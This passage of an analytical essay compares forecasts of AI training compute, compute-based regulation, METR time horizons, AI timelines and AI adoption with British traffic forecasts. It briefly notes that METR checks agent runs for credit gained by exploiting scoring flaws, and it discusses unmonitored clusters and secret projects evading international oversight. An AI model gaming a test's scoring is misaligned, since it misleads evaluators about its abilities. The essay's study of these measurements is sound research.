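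The forecast missed by more because it started from AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large project for its time. The 1989 traffic forecast also started from a peak, after five years of boom. But it would have been wrong to take the miss as a sign of a plateau, because compute kept growing 5-fold a year. That is a doubling time of 5.2 months, or about 3,000-fold growth over five years.

### Missing measurements

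As of July 2026, the largest known training run was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, 19 months after Gemini Ultra, and used ten times as much compute. That is growth of 4.3 times a year, within Epoch AI's range of 4 to 6. If compute grew 5 times a year from Grok 4, the largest run would use about 5 × 10^27 operations by December 2026.

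Nobody outside the companies can tell whether such a run exists. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. A rate "since 2020" is therefore based mostly on older models. Traffic forecasters, by contrast, could compare their forecasts with roadside counts.

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the 10^26 figure includes the later stages of training, after the model has learned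 to predict text.

Anthropic had given an earlier hint in March 2025, when it told the blogger Simon Willison that its model Sonnet 3.7 did not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, as Willison (2025) noted in a correction. Outsiders still made high estimates. For example, Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 and now concluded that several of them were probably below 10^26.

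Kaplan wrote "most", however, and Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more. The statement therefore does not directly contradict Epoch AI's trend, which follows the largest runs, but it does show how uncertain the measurements are. If the latest estimates in a five-year series were three times too high, compute would have grown 4 times a year instead of 5. In the same week, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported that Sacks, a former White House adviser, put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOPs, ten times the level that most Claude models stayed under.

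### Doing more with the same compute

Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to the recent growth in what models can do. Researchers measure improvements in algorithms by how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which they call algorithmic efficiency. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet took 1/44 as much compute in 2019 as in 2012. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown by a factor of 1.7 a year.

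In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at about sixfold a year, a doubling time of less than five months. The earlier estimate covers image recognition and the later one a range of newer benchmarks, so they do not prove that progress sped up. But a forecaster who applied the older rate to newer models would have expected a 13-fold gain in five years, while the later rate gives almost 8,000-fold.

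If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 6-fold, developers gain as much as if compute alone had grown 30-fold. If compute per model stopped growing, the 6-fold gain from efficiency would remain. The split between the two also depends on uncertain estimates of compute. When outsiders overestimate the compute used to train a recent model, they underestimate how efficiently its developer trained it, so under Kaplan's correction algorithms account for more of the gain and compute for less.

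Finding more efficient algorithms also takes compute, though, because researchers find them by running experiments. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company could therefore keep its final training runs small while using more and more compute to learn how to do so.

### How many models would pass a threshold

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would be trained with more than 10^25 and 10^26 operations, because governments had begun using these thresholds in rules. Like a traffic model, their method starts from a total and distributes it.

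They first projected that the compute used for all AI work would grow 4.1 times a year. This is an average of one estimate of that growth, 3.4 times a year, and the historical rate for training compute, 6.3 times a year, with the lower figure given three times as much weight. Next they assigned 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 to training models for release, and the rest to experiments and to running models for users. Finally they split the training compute among models of different sizes, assuming that proportions would stay similar to those in 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest received 90% of it.

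The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Operations | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Known count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | about 30 in April 2025 |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 2 in April 2025 |
| Above 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | none by July 2026 |

The forecast for 10^25 was on track at first. The count was 24 at the end of 2024 and rose by six in the next three and a half months. At that pace, it would reach about 45 by the end of 2025, which was the median forecast. For 10^27, a count of zero is within the forecast range.

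The forecast of 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 looks too high. It required 22 new ones in about twenty months, and most of the 2026 models from Anthropic, a leading developer, were below that threshold. If other companies were similar, the true number may be under 12, the bottom of the forecast's range. Nobody has published enough to determine the number, and any count by outsiders would include models whose compute they had overestimated.

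Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the test years. Wadud and Baierl raised the same objection about car use.

If the 10^26 forecast proves too high, the total supply of chips is unlikely to be the reason. The lower of the two growth estimates had the stock of computing power available for AI growing by a factor of 2.25 a year, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. The error is more likely in how the method divided the total. In the terms of the traffic reviews, that would be model error, and it would have occurred even though one of the main inputs was too low that year.

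### Compute per run and compute in total

Growth in the world's stock of AI chips has been much more visible than growth in the largest training runs. Epoch AI expresses the stock's total capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second.

| Quantity | Growth | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5 times a year since 2020 | about 5 × 10^26 operations (largest known) |
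| All AI chips sold so far | 3 times in 2025 | 20 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
| Chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times a year since 2024 | no total given |
| Largest data centre | doubles every 7 months | 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4 times a year, 2023–2025 | 1.7 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times a year | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |

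The doubling time of the largest data centre is from Epoch AI, and the figure for Anthropic's spending is from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Chip sales grew about 6-fold in 2023, so their growth has already slowed once. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2026, the total will pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

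If chips run at a third of their peak speed during training, one H100 would need about 3.5 million days to perform 10^26 operations. OpenAI's 1.7 million could do it in two days, and all the chips sold by the end of 2025 could do it in about four hours. No company could train one model on all of them, but a single run of this size uses only a small part of the total computing capacity. The rest goes to experiments, serving users and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose advertisements.

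A forecast based only on the size of training runs would therefore miss most of the growth in compute. The reverse happened with British traffic after 2000, when the nearly flat total hid the growth in van traffic.

### Limits to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied four things that might stop the growth of training runs before 2030: electric power, chip production, training data, and the delay in passing information between chips. Power was the tightest limit and delay the loosest. The study concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. If training compute grew 5 times a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that size in early 2029. At 4 times a year it would do so in late 2029, so by the study's estimate the trend could continue for most of the decade.

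A nine-month run of that size needs about 25 million H100-equivalents working at a third of peak speed, more than companies had bought in total by the end of 2025. The largest data centre in 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million. If the size of the largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 25 million in early 2029, just in time for such a run.

Known plans are slower than the trend. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028, but the record would need to be about 6 million by then to keep up. A company could spread a run over several sites, but the delay between them would then matter more.

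Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than nine months do not make economic sense, and that frontier models will reach this length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. One reason is that a developer who trains for longer is stuck with the algorithms and chips available when the run began. Once runs stop getting longer, annual growth in training compute falls from 5 times to about 3.6 times, unless developers add chips faster.

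Money may be the hardest limit, as it was in 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. In Epoch AI's example, they start at 20% and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, which brings their share to about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry more than doubled its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

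Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It calculated in June 2026 that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or spend savings to continue.

Growth in AI training compute will probably slow over a long period, as growth in British traffic did, rather than stop suddenly. Even if investment stayed flat, the stock of chips would grow for years, and developers could keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

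### Testing the parallel with traffic

Compute is one of the drivers of what AI can do, whereas traffic was the outcome forecasters wanted to predict. So although the 2018 extrapolation looks like the traffic forecasts on a chart, overpredicting compute corresponds to overpredicting income, a driver of traffic. Such an error matters only to the extent that other drivers don't make up for it.

The British traffic forecast for 2050 barely fell when officials cut its income and population inputs in 2022, because other changes offset most of the cut. In AI, efficiency more than offset the shortfall in training compute. Capability on Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, compared with 6 a year for the older type of model, even though compute was far below the 2018 trend line.

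A forecast can also be wrong when its inputs are right. Wadud and Baierl's models for France and Britain overpredicted traffic even with the correct incomes and fuel prices. An accurate forecast of compute to 2030 would likewise leave open what developers get out of it. The two cases differ most in who controls the inputs. No motorist can decide how fast national income grows, but a few companies choose how much compute to buy and whether to use it for one large run or thousands of experiments.

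### Rules that use a compute threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations carry "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on their developers. The Biden administration's framework for AI exports, since withdrawn, set its threshold at 10^26, as does California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the implementation of the California law to influence AI rules elsewhere. Compute suits regulators because developers can calculate it before a model exists and it has tended to rise with capability. But a fixed threshold depends on a forecast that models worth regulating will stay above it and others below it.

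The forecast can fail because ordinary models come to exceed the threshold. Kumar and Manning expected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, and warned that this could overstretch regulators and burden many developers. David Sacks similarly objected that a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP would raise costs for smaller companies and favour richer ones.

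A compute threshold can also fail because capable models fall below it. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that needed 10^26 operations can be matched using 10^25 about fifteen months later. Duties that apply to each model above 10^26 would already exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, though probably not its largest.

Raising the threshold along with the frontier solves only the first problem. Kumar and Manning calculated that a rule for all models trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But if the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year while the compute needed for any given capability falls sixfold, the threshold rises 30-fold a year relative to what that capability requires. Such a rule suits regulators who care about the newest risks, but it is poorly suited to a danger that begins at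 a fixed level of ability, such as help with making a weapon.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set limits by pretraining loss instead of compute. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later training. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought this was much better than using compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration of AI research.

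Kaplan welcomed the data but saw drawbacks in the measure because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. A limit on loss could push developers to rely more on that stage, adding safety risks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with a measure of how much of the development work AI does itself, and give outside evaluators access.

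The problem is harder for international agreements. One proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, assuming that inspectors could monitor every chip cluster large enough to exploit them. The commenter backslashN fears that low compute figures undermine this assumption, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster may soon be enough. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

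Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. In his example, Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods cut the requirement to a third. Matching Fable 5 would then take 10^26 operations, and a stronger model would take more. If the requirement fell sixfold every year, however, matching Fable 5 would take less compute than the EU's threshold in a little over a year.

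## 2021 to 2026: forecasts of AI capability

The first public forecasts of how well AI models would perform a task were far too low. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, of which the best model at the time solved about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. *AI's bewildering rate of change* compares this forecast with the roughly 50% that AI achieved. The exact score, by a Google model, was 50.3%, so the forecast error was −75%.

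The same forecasters had expected 52% in June 2025, so models reached that level about three years early. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly bold. However, progress fell short of the forecast on a benchmark that tests whether image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament between June and October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes its 169 participants, some of them experts in a field and others "superforecasters" who had done well in earlier contests. The median expert expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold standard in July 2025. The experts had given an 8.6% chance of this happening that early, and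 the superforecasters 2.3%. On MATH, the experts gave a 21% chance of a score as high as models later reached, and the superforecasters 9%. Google published its 50.3% score on MATH as the tournament was opening, so most of the forecasters could have known of it.

Events given a 9% chance do sometimes happen, and these misses are not independent, because the same AI boom lies behind all of them. But general forecasting skill did little to prevent them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025, and that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters were less accurate on the AI questions.

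### How METR measures a time horizon

A score on MATH is hard to relate to useful work, which is the appeal of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it got credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally METR fits a curve, which one can write as

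p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the chance is one half. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, but it describes one model's success on tasks of different lengths, so it is not evidence about whether progress will flatten.

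If a model's 50% horizon is h and its fitted slope is b, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h/4^(1/b). With b = 0.7, a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 20 minutes. A few failures on very easy tasks can make the slope too shallow, and so the 80% horizon too short. In March, METR (2026) reported that fitting other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

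A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. It does not cover everything a professional does in two hours, because METR timed people who were new to each task, like newly hired contractors, and used tasks whose results a computer could check.

### Twenty months on the seven-month trend

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the newest models, stood at about one hour. Twenty months on the same trend gives

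1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7.2 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The trend forecast was 73% too low, and would have reached 27 hours around the end of 2027, about 13 months later. Horizons grew from 1 hour to 27 in 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months on average.

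Those 27 hours come from new, harder tasks, which weakens the comparison, much as rebasing did for traffic. METR had changed its tasks once before, in January 2026, when it went from 170 tasks to 228, re-estimated 14 models and published the effect (METR, 2026).

| Model | Old tasks, minutes | New tasks, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
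| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's revision changed the growth rate, so it was more like the later re-count of minor roads than the British rebasing of 1989. Time horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones. Changing the tasks made a 3.7-fold difference, about the same as the gap between 7.2 hours and 27. But the ratio between the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

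A change of tasks could therefore explain all of the November gap or almost none of it. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored roughly 12 hours on the January tasks, compared with 3 hours on the seven-month trend. In a March check, METR left out the tasks anyone can download, which cut that figure by 40% to about 7 hours, still more than twice the trend. So the trend was already too low, by an uncertain amount, before the new tasks were introduced.

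Outsiders who have reanalysed METR's time horizon data mostly trust the growth rate more than the levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. ErnestScribbler did not test for differences in skill between the people hired for easy and hard tasks. If METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, their times would be too short, and the growth rate would be wrong as well.

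Doublings of the time horizon may also represent unequal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily only outside that range. A model whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If so, some of the growth before 2025 required little improvement in capability, unlike the growth since then.

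### Scores with a maximum

No model can score more than 100% on MATH, so the score had to flatten however fast models improved. The odds of solving a problem measure improvement better. When the score rose from 7% to 50.3% in a year, the odds rose 13-fold, from about one problem solved for every 13 failed to about one for each failure. If the odds rose 13-fold in each of the next two years, the score would reach 93% and then 99.5%. The yearly gains would be 43, 43 and 6 points, so a forecaster who watched only the score would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed sharply in the third year.

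Scores on the Remote Labor Index are now in the steep middle of such a curve. The index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. If the score multiplied by the same factor in the next 13 months, it would reach an impossible 680%. If it rose by the same number of points, it would reach 80%, and if its odds improved by the same factor, it would reach 95%. The forecaster has to choose among these methods before seeing more data, and that choice affects the forecast more than the measurements do.

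A time horizon has no maximum, because there is always a longer task. METR fitted an exponential in March 2025 because it matched the data better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. A horizon could conceivably become infinite, if a system could do anything people can, however long it takes them.

The tasks can still become too easy to measure the best models. Once a model solves nearly all of them, too few failures remain to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR noted in its February 2026 progress report that its enlarged task set was nearly saturated, and warned in May that results above 16 hours were unreliable on its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of these and estimated the rest. Longer tasks are expensive to make. Timing two people on each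 of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. A plateau on the chart could therefore mean either that models have stopped improving or that METR's tasks can no longer measure the improvement.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

Forecasters closer to the industry made the opposite mistake in 2025 by expecting too much progress. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. He judged that progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate, without any very large jump.

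The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had published its best-known scenario that April. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described companies automating their coding and then building superintelligence, all in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been the most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later, as happens when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. The group has since revised its dates repeatedly.

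| Published | Milestone | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coding automated, then superintelligence | 2027 (most likely year) |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 to January 2030 (medians of three authors) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 (likely, according to all authors) |

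An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to fire all its human software engineers to do so. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets the same test for research staff, which makes it a harder milestone. The forecast dates for these milestones had moved later by the end of 2025, then moved earlier three times in a row.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Few forecasters publish checks of their own predictions.

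The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change in the forecast partly to a change in measurement. METR had adopted a better set of tasks in the January revision described above, which shortened the measured doubling time by a fifth.

In August the group switched its forecasting method from time horizons to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had come to doubt that any particular time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, so they assumed instead that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. But the starting value is hard to know.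 A METR study had measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With a starting uplift of 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

The November revision followed a single report, for which METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a capability index at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

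Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. They now estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

In an invented example, METR would get an estimate this high half the time if the speed-up were real, and one time in ten if it were much smaller. A 4% probability that the speed-up is real would then rise to 17%, which is (0.04 × 0.5) / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1). The group revised its forecast much further because it concluded that its model had been wrong. That may well be right, but the group could not determine why the model had been wrong. For its main forecast, it kept the old model and threw out every simulated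 future that did not match METR's estimate, which corrected the starting point but left the model's explanation mostly unchanged.

Some simpler extrapolations that leave out any further speed-up support the forecast, with dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. But several of these start from Anthropic's own figures, so they provide little independent support.

### The case for expecting a slowdown

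The Department of Transport raised its traffic forecast in 1989 after traffic had grown faster than forecast for five years, and growth slowed almost immediately. AI forecasts have also been too low, including those of 2021 and 2022 and the seven-month trend, and the dates published in November 2026 are based on the fastest growth anyone has measured. Forecasters who raise their estimates after a surprise assume that its cause will last, and there are reasons to think that the cause of the recent AI growth may not.

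One such cause is reinforcement learning. Companies spent little compute on it before late 2024 and a great deal afterwards. If its share of a company's training compute rises from 1% to 50% in a year or two, the company cannot repeat that fiftyfold increase, because compute for reinforcement learning can then grow only as fast as the total. The gains were also uneven. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones.

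METR's November tests showed the same unevenness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like fixing a bug. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

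In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the boldest version of this case, using figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that, at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times those Google measured. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. A constant gap would matter little to a forecast of growth, since real work could lag the tests by a fixed interval. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap widened between June and October 2026, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months is a short record, however, and his comparison depends on converting one index into another.

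The Remote Labor Index is evidence to the contrary. People judge its projects, and no program can score them, yet the best result rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. Progress on this kind of work started later but has not stalled.

### The case that AI speeds up its own development

Traffic forecasters could treat income and fuel prices as independent of traffic, but AI now does part of the work that improves AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Infobae reported from the company's October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

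The 45-fold increase in code has plainly not brought a 45-fold increase in research progress. Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled how the two are related, though some of his colleagues dispute his conclusions. One argument in the discussion of his model is that if writing code once took half of an engineer's time, and each piece of code still needed as much other work as before, then instant coding could at most double the output of code. Output rose far more than that, so either the other work has also become faster or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

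Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from overall progress back to researchers. AI speeds up the search for better algorithms but doesn't increase the number of chips a company owns. The estimates of training compute give growth rates of fivefold a year for compute and sixfold for algorithmic efficiency, which are 1.61 and 1.79 in natural logarithms and add up to 3.40. If the total doubles to 6.80 and compute stays at 1.61, algorithms must supply 5.19, which is 2.9 times their old rate. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, and she carries forward a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

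Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling both doubles the rate of discovery, while labour alone would have to quadruple to do the same. Discovering things 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra raises this to about 10, because the easy ideas run out after months of faster discovery. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put their own speed-up at about 12 times. This is weaker support for Cotra's figure than it seems, since METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, judged the company's staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and people's poor record at judging such speed-ups.

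Whether the process feeds on itself depends on a race between faster research and harder ideas. A standard way to write it is

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β),

where A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, L is research labour, λ is how much extra labour helps and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. As long as people do the research, L grows slowly and the last term drags growth down. If AI does the research, L rises in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes c × A^(λ−β). With λ = 0.5 and no extra compute for experiments, a hundredfold gain in A raises growth 2.5 times if β is 0.3, and cuts it by 60% if β is 0.7. Traffic on a logistic curve can only grow more slowly as it rises. That is a real difference between the two cases, and no amount of similarity between the charts removes it.

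Nobody has a good measurement of β. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far. Doubling times have also shortened, which fits the argument. Greenblatt put them at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and METR's latest figure is about 110. But each change of tasks makes these figures harder to compare, and a large one-off cause would also shorten the doubling time for a while.

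Outsiders can't examine most of the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### What would tell the two apart

Time horizons will help in the short run. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and continues in three ways.

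| Doubling time | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Back to 7 months | 89 hours | 290 hours |
| Steady at 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 3.6 months, then 10% shorter each time | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |

After one year, a return to the old trend would give a figure about a third of the steady path's, a difference METR could probably detect. The two faster paths would differ by a factor of 1.4, which is less than METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5, about a factor of 2 in either direction. They would separate clearly only in the second year, when one of them reaches tasks that take a person more than a year. METR could not time people on such tasks before the forecast date.

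Models' performance on work that no program can score, such as evaluation design, would give an earlier signal. If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks caused the acceleration, models should keep failing at evaluation design while their coding horizons grow. If AI is improving research itself, those failures should start to disappear. The internal horizons at OpenAI and Google, which Naam uses, are also relevant, provided that the companies keep publishing them and don't change the definition.

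Comparing companies would also help. The firm with the best internal AI should improve faster than the rest, and Anthropic's 1.9, compared with 1.4 for all developers, fits that pattern. METR offers two more ordinary explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The closest equivalent to Wadud and Baierl's test of peak car would be to fit a model of progress to compute and staff numbers up to October 2025, then feed in the actual compute and staff numbers since. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the model should underpredict progress by more each quarter. A one-off cause would open a gap that then stays the same size. The test would need only a few quarters of data, but companies keep their compute, headcount and unreleased test results private.

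## 2023 to 2026: forecasts of AI adoption and of the electricity it will need

People use "adoption" to mean at least four things: how many people have tried AI, how many use it regularly, how many firms use it and how much work it does. These can change at different rates, as British car and van traffic did after 2000.

The best American figures on individuals' use of AI come from the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, who have surveyed adults aged 18 to 64 since August 2024 about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Their latest results are in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, tabulates the answers.

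| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% (August 2024) | 60.8% (August 2026) |
| Workers who use it for their job | 40.7% (November 2025) | 40.5% (August 2026) |
| Employees who use AI daily | 8% (mid-2025) | 13% (February 2026) |
| Firms that use AI | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| Working time that generative AI saves | 1.6% (early 2025) | 2.1% (August 2026) |

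The daily figures come from Gallup polls. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports the later one, in which half of employees used AI at work at least occasionally. Only about a quarter of those employees used it daily.

The share of workers using generative AI for their job did not grow between November 2025 and August 2026, while the share of firms using AI rose by about two-fifths. Generative AI use outside work also kept rising, from 49.7% at the end of 2025 to 54.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

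It is too early to call this a peak, because use at work has paused before. It was 33% in August 2024 and 31% that November, then rose by almost ten points in a year. Estimates of the starting level also differ. Bick and colleagues first reported that nearly 40% of adults used generative AI in late 2024, but Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* now gives 45% for August 2024. Either use fell within months or, more likely, they revised the estimate, as British statisticians revised their traffic figures.

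### Why estimates run from 18% to 78%

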